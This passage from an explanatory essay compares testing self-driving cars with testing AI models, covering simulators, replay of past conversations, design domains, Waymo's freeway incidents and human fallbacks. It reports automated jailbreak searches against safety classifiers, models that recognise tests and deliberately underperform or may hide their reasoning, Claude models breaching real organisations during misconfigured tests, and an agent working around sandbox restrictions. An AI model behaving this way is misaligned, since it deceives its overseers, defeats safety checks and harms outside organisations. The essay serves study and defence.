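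Later searches have often succeeded where earlier ones failed. In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues built test cases in which brute force had shown that a triggering input existed, and the automated attacks of the time mostly couldn't find it. They concluded in *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?* that failed attacks were not proof of safety. The next month, Zou, Wang and colleagues presented a better search method in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It got one open model to comply with nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and some of the prompts it found also worked on commercial models.

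Defences have fared similarly. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but the original tests had mainly measured resistance to attacks that weren't designed for them.

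A longer search isn't always enough either. Anthropic invited people to attack a version of Claude guarded by separate classifiers that screen questions and answers. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on most forbidden questions. In February 2025 the company put online a newer version that refused fewer harmless requests, and within a week one participant had found a universal jailbreak. A year later, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, described an automated search that also produced universal jailbreaks against such classifiers. The classifiers only show whether they have blocked a request, but the search built a graded score from those yes-or-no responses. It needed a very large number of blocked requests, so a company that monitors for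 many blocked requests from the same source might notice it.

A developer who offers as evidence a search that found no failures should report how many attempts it made, what access the searchers had, and whether they adapted their methods to this particular system. Results on planted failures would show whether the search can find failures at all. It would also help to know whether near misses were still getting closer to failure when the search stopped, in which case it probably ended too early. The developer can't check this without a graded score of how close each attempt came, and most tests of refusals from outside the company don't have one.

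## Simulators for cars and simulated environments for AI agents

Searches for failures mostly run in simulation, so their results depend on how well the simulation matches the real world. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways a mismatch can mislead testers. If the simulator is easier than the road, the car passes tests it would fail in real driving, which gives false confidence. Faults in the simulator can also cause false alarms, and engineers then spend time on failures that would never happen.

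### What a simulator has to get right

In the earlier cut-in example, the automated vehicle closes on the other car at 30 km/h and needs half a second to react. Suppose the road is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s², but the simulator assumes 6 m/s². In the simulator, the vehicle avoids a crash at any gap above about 10 metres, but on the road it needs nearly 13. Every test with a gap between those two values gives false confidence. If the two braking figures were swapped, the same tests would give false alarms. At 25 metres the error makes no difference, because the vehicle stops in time either way.

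A simulator can therefore be good enough for one test and useless for another. It has to reproduce whatever decides the test's result. For braking, that is mainly road friction and delays. For recognising a pedestrian, it is the camera image, including details that a person wouldn't notice but that may affect the output of the car's neural network.

Small errors can also grow during a run. In a closed-loop simulation, what the car does affects what it meets next, so a slight error in its position changes every later camera image. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even minor inaccuracies in a model can change the outcome significantly. Testers can replay a recording of real traffic instead of inventing the surroundings, but recorded road users can't react. If the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the rest of the recording no longer matches what would have happened.

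### Checking a driving simulator against the road

*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on simulated rain, describes direct and indirect ways to check a simulator. A direct check compares the simulated conditions with real ones, such as the density of the raindrops. An indirect check compares how the system behaves in each, such as the distance at which its camera loses sight of another vehicle. The indirect check is closer to what a tester needs to know, but a simulator can pass it by luck, for example if the simulated rain is too light and the simulated camera is too poor, so that the two errors cancel out.

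The most convincing check on a simulation is to run the same case in simulation and in the real world. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used simulation to choose test cases, then ran them with a real car on a test track. It concluded that simulation can be effective at picking cases for the track, and that testers can systematically evaluate the gap between simulation and the track.

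Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that tried to measure or reduce the gap between driving simulation and reality. More than half (132) compared simulated results directly with matching real ones, but mostly on intermediate quantities. Of the 235 studies, 107 measured sensor data or object detection, and 96 measured how the car drove, such as its speed or path. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported how often the car passed its test or how often a human had to take over. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that making a simulator more realistic doesn't by itself show that simulated and physical tests would lead to the same verdict.

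Testers can find some simulator errors without road tests. The same driver-assistance system can get different results in different simulators, and some simulators give different results when a tester repeats the same run. If two simulators disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement doesn't rule out a shared error.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A proposed amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require them to document the scope and identify the limitations of each set of simulation tools.

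### Simulators that are themselves neural networks

Some newer driving simulators are world models, neural networks that generate video of a road and continue it in response to the car's steering and braking. Engineers can check a conventional simulator part by part because someone wrote its physics as equations, but a world model learns its physics from recordings and has no written equations to inspect.

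*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of evidence for such a simulator, each requiring the ones below it.

| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| 0 | The generated video looks realistic and stays stable |
| 1 | Different actions by the car lead to correspondingly different futures |
| 2 | The responses match reality within declared conditions and for a declared length of time, and the simulator refuses anything outside them |
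| 3 | When something fails at or beyond those limits, testers can tell whether the simulator or the car was at fault |
| 4 | Within the limits, results in the simulator correlate with results on the road |

A simulator's performance at the lowest level does not predict its performance at the next. Oefinger and colleagues compared two driving world models, Vista and Epona, and the one with the more realistic video followed the car's actions less well. Two models are a small sample, but there is a general reason to expect this. World models learn mostly from recordings of human drivers, who rarely do anything extreme, so the models' response to an extreme manoeuvre is largely a guess. A directed search for failures favours unusual situations, where such a simulator is least reliable.

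### Environments for testing AI agents

Testers commonly give an AI agent one of three environments to act in. The first is a sandboxed computer, a closed-off machine with real files and programs, as in coding tests where the agent has to fix a fault in an existing program. The second is a mock website, a working copy of something like a shop or an email service, filled with invented accounts. The third is a set of tools imitated by a language model, which makes up a plausible reply when the agent tries to send a payment or search a database, as in Anthropic's auditing tool Petri.

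| Environment | What behaves as it would in real use | What is usually missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed computer | Programs, files and error messages | Colleagues, live services, the clutter of a computer in daily use |
| Mock website | Buttons, forms and their effects | The volume and oddity of real content |
| Imitated tools | Very little, though almost any tool can be imitated | Consistency, such as a deleted file staying deleted |

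Imitated tools are the most similar to a driving world model. The imitation is a learned system that nobody has verified, and it can look convincing without responding correctly to what the agent does. Oefinger and colleagues' levels would apply to it almost unchanged. For instance, an imitated banking tool that accepts every payment would fail at level 1.

There is much less evidence on whether results in these environments match real use. Driving researchers can check a simulated cut-in by running the same one on a track. Checking an agent the same way means comparing its simulated behavior with what it does for real users after release, which usually only the developer can see. OpenAI's deployment simulation study is useful partly because it makes that comparison.

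### Replaying past conversations

The study, by Williams and colleagues, replaces invented test prompts with conversations that have already taken place. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
3. Have the candidate model write the next answer.
4. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have another model count the known kinds.
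5. After release, make the same counts on real conversations and compare.

The 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations came from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the replay software and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Both sets of predictions were therefore blind, but only the first came before the release. The analyses of the earlier models were retrospective.

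When the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test set of hard prompts.

Those percentages stand for 12 and 7 correct out of the same 13 cases, only four of which belong to the blind forecast. The two methods disagreed in five cases, and replay was right in all five. Three of the five concerned extremism, where no model failed any of the hard prompts, and a fixed test set that every model passes can't detect a model getting worse. Among the 14 smaller changes, replay got the direction right for eight and the hard prompts for nine.

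Replay also predicts the rates themselves, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 according to OpenAI. But a developer could instead assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one, and this guess did about as well. For GPT-5.4, replay beat the guess in 11 of the 20 categories, but replay's average score was no better. Replay did worse on harassment, for example, where it predicted 36.5 cases per 100,000 answers. The previous model's rate was 56.0, and the new model's true rate was 63.4.

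Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better where rates really changed, beating the assumption of no change in eight of 11 such categories. Developers most want to know about these categories but can't identify them before the release, so they have to act on all 20 forecasts, including those where assuming no change would have been more accurate.

OpenAI says it can't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. Behaviour just below that rate would still occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages.

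### Separating a bad simulation from a change in traffic

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product, or because users of the new model send different messages. To measure the first effect, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The messages and the model were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates came from the replay environment. To measure the second, they compared GPT-5.4's answers to its own users' messages with its answers to messages sent to GPT-5.2.

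The environment caused most of the largest errors. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the faked browser searches, where replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was running the replays on different software from the live product, a setup they have since changed.

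Driving engineers would recognise this finding, because they can also replay a recorded drive through the software that produced it and check whether the simulator gives the same result. The finding is good news for replay, since engineers can repair an environment but can't stop users from changing. But the traffic error was small for a pair of fairly similar models. Williams and colleagues caution that the result doesn't cover a sudden jump in capability, such as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

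### Imitated tools for coding agents

Replaying one answer is easy in a chat but much harder for a coding agent, because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and send network requests. Testers often cannot recreate everything those calls touched, and running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools for about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. The model could see what the tools had returned in the original run, run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and look up past tool calls with their results. It also had read-only access to some network services.

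To test realism, researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. It picked the simulated run as real 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Replaying GPT-5.4's own tasks through GPT-5.4 gave misbehaviour rates close to those in real use. Replays with GPT-5.5 predicted more misbehaviour in most categories.

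This is probably the best available evidence that imitated tools can substitute for real ones, but it has two limitations. GPT-5.4 was both the imitator and the judge, and a more capable model might notice things it missed. The record of the original run is also less useful when the new model acts very differently, and new kinds of failure are most likely to appear in those runs.

### Whether coverage becomes a matter of sample size

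For ordinary chat, Williams and colleagues seem right that, with replay, coverage only requires simulating enough conversations and noticing the misbehaviour in them. But noticing it gets harder as misbehaviour gets rarer, because false alarms come to far outnumber real cases. To expect ten cases of something that happens once in ten million conversations, a developer would have to replay 100 million, and a grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000 would add about 10,000 false alarms.

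There is also little evidence that the search detects new kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 answers, which let them rule out new kinds more common than about one in 35,000. The only support for this assumption is the retrospective detection of calculator hacking, a single, fairly common behaviour.

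A replay of recorded use, however large, leaves out new uses. In chat, it also stops after a single answer, so it can't show how a user would react or where a long exchange would lead. A recorded drive has a similar limit, because it stops being valid once the car departs from it. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments, but those experiments measured the rates of known misbehaviour in ordinary chat. The result may be different for tasks in which an agent works for hours and builds on its own mistakes.

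The logs do contain attackers' messages, but the attackers wrote them for the old model and would adapt to the new one. Williams and colleagues recommend keeping adversarial tests alongside replay for this kind of risk and very rare failures.

### Models that recognise a test

Cars don't normally behave better on a proving ground than on the road. The best-known exception is Volkswagen's diesel cars. The company admitted in 2015 that their software detected emissions tests and ran the exhaust controls fully only during them. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. This makes simulated tests of AI different in kind from simulated driving.

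Williams and colleagues measured test recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly, GPT-5.2 classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| While answering, it reasons that someone is testing its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) | 0.018% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 1.2–26.8%, in alignment tests |
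| While answering, it reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.84–76% |

The model usually relied on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a typical test name. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

Other models can also tell tests from real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. All 12 models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so these figures may well be too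 low for current models.

Li and colleagues also found a weakness in replay. How test-like a real conversation seemed depended partly on which model had written the assistant's side, and conversations with Claude looked the most genuine, even to GPT and Gemini models. The difference remained when a new model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. This matters less for OpenAI, which replays one GPT-5 model's conversations through another GPT-5 model, than for testers who replay public ChatGPT conversations through another company's model. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same family of models.

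A model that recognises a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act on it, so the 99% figures are closer to an upper bound than to a measure of harm. Still, even a modest reaction could badly distort results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it thinks it is in a test and in 5% when it doesn't (both rates are invented). A test that it recognises 99% of the time would show about 1.04% misbehaviour. In real use, where it suspects a test 5.4% of the time, the rate would be about 4.8%.

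There is direct evidence of the reaction. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened a model's internal signals that correspond to being in a test, and its safety-relevant behaviour changed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that researchers could also manipulate such signals in open models, and that the signals persist when the test is reworded.

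The reaction doesn't always make a model look safer. A model that believes it is in a simulation may behave badly because it expects no consequences. It may also mistake a safety test for a test of ability, and *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that this interpretation predicts compliance with the request. Testers therefore can't apply a single correction to their results, as they could for a simulator whose brakes were always too strong by the same amount.

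Training can make a model more likely to reason that it is being tested, even if no one intends this. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined a stage of o3's training that aimed only to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment training. Over this stage, the share of answers in alignment tests in which o3 reasoned that someone was testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI says reasoning about grading and oversight also increased in more recent training runs.

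Later safety training gave mixed results. In one test, o3 learned that scoring well on a quiz would stop its release. The share of runs in which it deliberately did badly rose from 1.7% late in capability training to 10.8% in the released model. In another test, which put o3 under pressure to falsify records, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether this apparent improvement means the model learned better motives or stopped writing down its reasoning about being watched. If it only stopped writing the reasoning down, a tester who counts such remarks would wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

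Li and colleagues suggest that developers report how easily models can identify each safety test as a test, alongside its results. Readers could then give less weight to a good score on a test that almost every model identifies, though this wouldn't correct the results.

### Tests that reached real systems

A simulation can also fail by being too closely connected to the real world. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that two Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, and code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a separate test.

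A simulated car cannot reach a real road, but a simulated computer network runs the same kinds of software as a real one, and only a boundary that someone has to set up correctly separates the two. Testers are under pressure to weaken that boundary, because access to live services makes a test more realistic and harder for the agent to recognise as a test. For coding agents, OpenAI compromised by giving read-only access to the model that imitates the tools and none to the agent under test.

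A faulty boundary around a test environment is more dangerous when a model correctly concludes that it is in a test. The model may treat everything it can reach as part of the exercise, and it would then attack a real company with no sign in its reasoning that it meant any harm. Such an escape can also go unnoticed for a long time. People notice at once when a car drives through the fence of a proving ground, but Anthropic disclosed the misconfigured tests about three months or more after the earliest of them.

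## Restricting use and falling back when the system meets something new

Simulation and replay extend testing, but they will always miss some situations. A developer can therefore permit only the uses it has tested and give the system a safe fallback for anything else, such as pulling over or asking a human for help. Driving engineers define the permitted conditions in an operational design domain. This approach works only if something detects that the system has left the tested conditions.

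### An operational design domain for AI

Khlaaf compares evaluating a general model to certifying aircraft, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements. Nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every purpose, and she thinks it would be just as unproductive to start by evaluating a general model on every conceivable task. She argues that each intended use should get its own risk assessment.

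A robotaxi's domain consists of things like roads, weather and speed. Khlaaf replaces these with five categories:

| Category | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field in which people use the system | Health, law, finance |
| Users and agents | Everyone with a part in the system, including people whose data it uses | End users, data labellers, a human who checks the output |
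| Vector | The part of the system through which harm could arise | Training data, source code, user interface |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that the system might treat worse | Race, age, disability |
| Assets | What the organisation has to protect | Data, money, computing power |

One of her worked examples is a neural network that looks for skin cancer. The assessor first fixes the application (health) and the part of the work under review (the design of the system, here its training), then considers how the other categories might combine to cause harm. Training data and race together suggest the hazard that the data may contain too few people from some groups. The trigger is use of the classifier on non-white skin, and the likely effect is that it misses a cancer or labels it benign.

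Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B on a scale adapted from a US military standard, where 2 means "critical", the second most severe of four classes, and B means "probable", the second most frequent of five. The developer then chooses a mitigation, rates the hazard again and repeats this until the remaining risk is acceptable.

She leaves the choice of mitigation open. One option is to collect more varied training images. Another is to restrict the classifier to skin tones on which it has passed its tests, and have software estimate the skin tone in each photograph and refer people with other skin tones to a dermatologist. This restriction would be a true operational design domain with a working boundary. It is feasible because the product does one thing and skin tone can be roughly measured, but it would withhold the tool from the people it already serves worst.

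The proposal has gaps even for narrow products. The "probable" in the rating is a judgement, and Khlaaf says that how to estimate likelihoods is beyond her paper's scope. Her lists of eight kinds of user or agent, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset also give an assessor 1,064 combinations to consider for a single application, before adding vectors. And the categories are better for reminding an assessor of hazards than for setting a boundary that software could enforce. Software can check whether a road is on a robotaxi's map, but it is harder to decide where "health" begins between a question about running shoes and one about chest pain.

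### When general use is the product

The obvious objection to allowing only assessed uses is that the developer would no longer be selling a general-purpose model, which people want because they can use it for things nobody listed.

Other companies that build narrower products on these models can define a domain. An insurer that uses a model to sort claims knows who its users are and what the output affects. Khlaaf also considers such companies, because many organisations that use AI had no part in developing it. People who know the use can then do the assessment, but this doesn't help assess a general-purpose chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot about a mole is using it for health, whatever its developer intended.

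So Khlaaf's proposal fits products better than it fits models. Model developers have mostly left general use unrestricted and restricted use in the few fields where they think misuse could be catastrophic.

### Access tiers

Both OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2026. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to give the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra only to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic built two products on one model, the heavily safeguarded Claude Fable 5.2 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations.

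In Khlaaf's terms, an access tier restricts the users and one or two applications but leaves everything else open. It is more like a driving licence than an operational design domain, because it restricts who may use the system more than the conditions in which it operates.

This suits cybersecurity quite well. A request to find flaws in server software is legitimate from the company that runs the server and dangerous from an intruder. The wording is often identical, so a filter that uses only the request's text can't distinguish them. A developer that has already checked an organisation's identity has at least some information about the purpose.

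Tiered access can fail for both approved and public users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 approved organisations have 40 users each and that thieves steal one account in 10,000 each month. They would then steal two of the 20,000 accounts every month. The public version may still have the strongest abilities, held back by refusals and filters that depend on wording. The universal jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute's automated search found were attacks on filters of this kind. The developer also has to restrict the right fields, because if a model has a dangerous ability that nobody tested for, everyone gets it on the day of release.

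### Waymo's freeway limits

The history of Waymo's freeway service shows that limits on use can fail even when a company fully controls the vehicles and a regulator oversees it. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the domain in which a company may run driverless cars. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo asks a second state agency to approve a new passenger safety plan because the DMV approved a larger domain in November 2025.

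Earlier that month Waymo had started driverless freeway trips around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov saying that freeway driving is "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Another Waymo executive said that roadworks and police activity, both central to what followed, can be different on freeways.

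| When (2026) | Entries into closed freeway areas | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and resumed trips from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight | Waymo narrowed the scope of its freeway driving on 6 November |
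| 9 November | Three | California banned Waymo from its freeways, Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

The April cars drove past signs that closed the ramps to planned construction zones. In May, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. In its first report to NHTSA on recall 26E035, dated 17 June, Waymo said it didn't yet have a remedy in place. It described one in an amended report, which NHTSA received on 2 July. The new software was better at recognising freeway construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made operational changes to keep cars out of planned construction zones, and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one.

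Two of the incidents that led to the state's ban came later, in the autumn. According to Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, three cars drove into a construction zone on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder.

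Waymo then changed its operating scope to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three days later, three more cars drove through stretches that road crews had coned off. This may have happened because Waymo could steer its cars away only from closures it knew about, but its public statements do not establish the cause.

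On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's robotaxis from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard" to public safety. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports the DMV's complaint that the new incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective action. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the DMV will reconsider.

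The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The second recall, 26E086, which Waymo filed on 19 November, covers the whole fleet. It has no final remedy, so the cars are staying off freeways for now.

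Waymo called the episodes largely isolated, and The Straits Times reports that none of the closed-lane events in the second recall caused a collision or an injury. The June filing gives no freeway mileage, so the 24 entries can't be turned into a rate or compared with how often human drivers enter closed lanes. But Koopman argues that a potentially severe event is a safety problem even when nobody gets hurt, because similar events will eventually hurt someone as a fleet grows. People work on foot in these zones, and a single entry at freeway speed could kill several of them.

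### Limits that need no recognition

Before the halt, most of Waymo's limits depended on the car's software, or whoever kept track of planned roadworks, recognising a closure. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it also fails to detect that the car has left its domain, so the same error causes both the driving and the limit to fail.

Keeping cars off freeways altogether is different because freeways don't move, so the route planner can use a map to exclude them and no car has to interpret cones. Waymo had used a similar stopgap for flooded roads earlier in the year, after NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). But excluding freeways eliminates every safe freeway trip along with the dangerous ones.

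Regulators can also send limits to the cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules, adopted by the state in April, that according to Sierra Daily News let local emergency officials declare a temporary no-entry zone and notify the companies. Cars already inside the zone have to leave. A similar system could help with roadworks, provided that road crews report where they put their cones.

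AI developers face the same choice between the two kinds of limit. An instruction not to forward private email depends on the model recognising which email is private. If the agent has no tool for sending email, the developer doesn't have to rely on the model's judgement, but the user loses a useful function, as Waymo's passengers lost freeway trips.

Taking a tool away from an AI agent is also a less reliable limit than taking a road off a robotaxi's map. The robotaxi cannot tamper with its map, but a capable agent can look for a way around a restriction, as Mythos 5 often did in Anthropic's weakened sandbox.

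### Noticing that a situation is new

If a developer wants to keep the useful cases, the system has to detect when it meets something outside its tested range. Koopman illustrates why this is hard with a car trained on dry days and rainy days. The data form two separate clusters, and a frozen road lies far from both. A damp road without puddles lies between them, and the software may arbitrarily treat it as dry or wet. A dry road with oil on it belongs among the dry days, but it's rare enough to be missing from the data.

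Software that measures how far a situation lies from the training data would probably flag the ice and might flag the damp road. It would very likely miss the oil, because almost everything the car can measure looks the same as on an ordinary dry day. New combinations of familiar things, such as the police officer hidden behind other traffic, are hard to flag for the same reason.

A passenger sometimes notices a problem before the car responds to it. Elliot Slade told CBS News that while he was riding through a closed freeway section in May, he could see construction signs, lights and police in the distance as the car sped up.

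A further problem for a general-purpose model is that people constantly bring it new tasks, nearly all of them harmless. If 1% of a billion daily conversations were unlike anything in the tests (both numbers are invented), a detector that flagged them would trigger ten million fallbacks a day. The detector would also miss many dangerous requests, because attackers can make them look ordinary.

### Four conditions for human help

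Robotaxi companies rely on people for the situations that the software can't handle. When a car is unsure, it can contact a remote assistant, a person who sees information from the car and answers a question or gives advice. Koopman considers this a necessary part of today's robotaxis and has no objection to it if companies do it safely. He thinks four things have to go right:

1. The car has to know when to ask. Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar situations, so this is far from solved.
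2. The assistant has to understand the situation. A live view may not be enough, because the important event may have come earlier, such as a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile back.
3. The assistant needs enough time and control to resolve the problem. Understanding a complicated scene may take tens of seconds or more, and a company may not allow its staff to move a car remotely.
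4. The assistant has to be right. If the car can't tell what colour a traffic light is, it also can't tell that the assistant has named the wrong colour.

Each condition matters only if the earlier ones hold. If each held 95% of the time when the earlier ones did, the arrangement would handle about 81% of new situations. If a car asked for help in only 60% of the situations where it needed help, even perfect assistants could not raise the share handled above 60%. The April and May freeway entries look mostly like failures of the first condition, since Waymo's recall report attributes them to cars that didn't recognise the closure or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

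The third condition also depends on how many cars need help at once. Suppose 3,000 cars are on the road and each sends one request an hour that takes two minutes to answer. On average, 100 assistants would be busy. If a power cut made 1,000 cars send requests in the same minute, those 100 people would need about 20 minutes to answer them all, even if they ignored every other request. Koopman wants companies to plan staffing for such surges, including those caused by hurricanes and earthquakes that they haven't yet experienced.

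He even says that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of the four conditions. That seems too strong as an account of causes, because a car can also make a bad decision in a situation that calls for no human help. But it's a useful way to sort incidents, since it separates cases with no request for help from cases where a request got a bad answer.

### A wrong answer in Austin

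An incident of the second sort happened on 12 January 2026, weeks after a Waymo software update meant to stop its cars passing school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. (The NTSB, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus in Austin stopped in the right lane of a road with no central divider to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, as Texas law requires. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

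The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth passenger vehicle went by. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and nobody crashed.

Two of Koopman's conditions plainly held, since the car asked for help and had stopped safely enough to wait. The fourth condition failed. The second may also have failed if the assistant couldn't see the lights or the arms properly, but the NTSB is still working on the probable cause. The wording of the question may also have been a problem, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and a "No" doesn't show which one the assistant was answering.

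The human answer made things worse here, because the car had been right to stop and could have stayed where it was. Whether a car should act on a "No" depends on how confident its software was beforehand. Suppose the software put the chance of active signals at 90%, and assistants give the wrong answer one time in 100. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still about 8%, or (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99). That is far too high for driving past children, so a sensible design would have the car ask a second person or wait for the arms to fold. The calculation also assumes that the software and the assistant make unrelated mistakes, but sun glare on the camera could easily mislead both.

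Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had no connection with Waymo, so the incident is poor evidence that robotaxis are worse than local drivers. It is better evidence about fallbacks, because testers who examined only the car's software would have seen it stop correctly and recorded a success.

### AI agents that ask, and monitors that stop them

An AI agent can fall back in similar ways. It can ask a person to approve an action, or a separate monitor can watch its actions and halt it. Koopman's conditions apply to both, though some are easier to meet than they are on the road.

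Having time to wait for an answer is the easiest requirement for AI agents to meet. A car that stops to wait may block a fire engine or get hit from behind. Most agents can wait overnight with little harm, although a few tasks are dangerous to leave half done, such as moving a company's records from one database to another.

A developer can also simply require approval for every action of a certain type, such as sending a message, spending money or deleting a file, and enforce this outside the model. The agent then doesn't have to recognise that anything is unusual. The rule misses harm from permitted actions. For example, an agent that needs no approval to edit shared documents might copy a password into one that strangers can read.

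Such rules also produce many requests for approval. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 deserves a refusal. The user would see a bad request about once every ten days, among 999 good ones. Reading each request for 30 seconds would take 50 minutes a day, and many people would start approving them without reading them. A developer can reduce the number of requests by letting the agent decide when to ask, but that brings back the problem of overconfidence.

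Understanding the situation is probably the hardest condition for an agent's user to meet. An action may be dangerous because of hidden instructions in a web page the agent read many steps earlier, while the user sees only a request to send a file. The agent usually writes the explanation too, and if the hidden instructions have misled it, its explanation may also be misleading. The assistant in Michigan also had to answer a question that the car's software had framed.

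Khlaaf's categories are useful here because an assessor who applies them must state the human's role, such as catching failures, slowing decisions down or taking responsibility for the result. A user who clicks "approve" on requests they can't evaluate fills only the last of these roles.

A monitor doesn't rely on the agent to ask, which matters most if the agent is working against its user or has followed an attacker's instructions. But the monitor has to recognise the dangerous situation and act in time. A monitor that reviews actions afterwards can stop an agent's next step but can't recover a file the agent has already sent to a stranger, so developers need to decide which actions should wait until the monitor has cleared them.

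A wrong approval does the most damage when nobody can undo the action. Developers can limit the damage by making actions reversible, for instance by holding each outgoing email for an hour or keeping deleted files for a month. Some actions, such as publishing a secret, can't be made reversible, so the approval has to be right the first time.

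## How new failures are found after release

Limits on use and human help deal with the situations that somebody or some software recognises. People discover other failures only when the product is in use, and such a discovery takes five steps:

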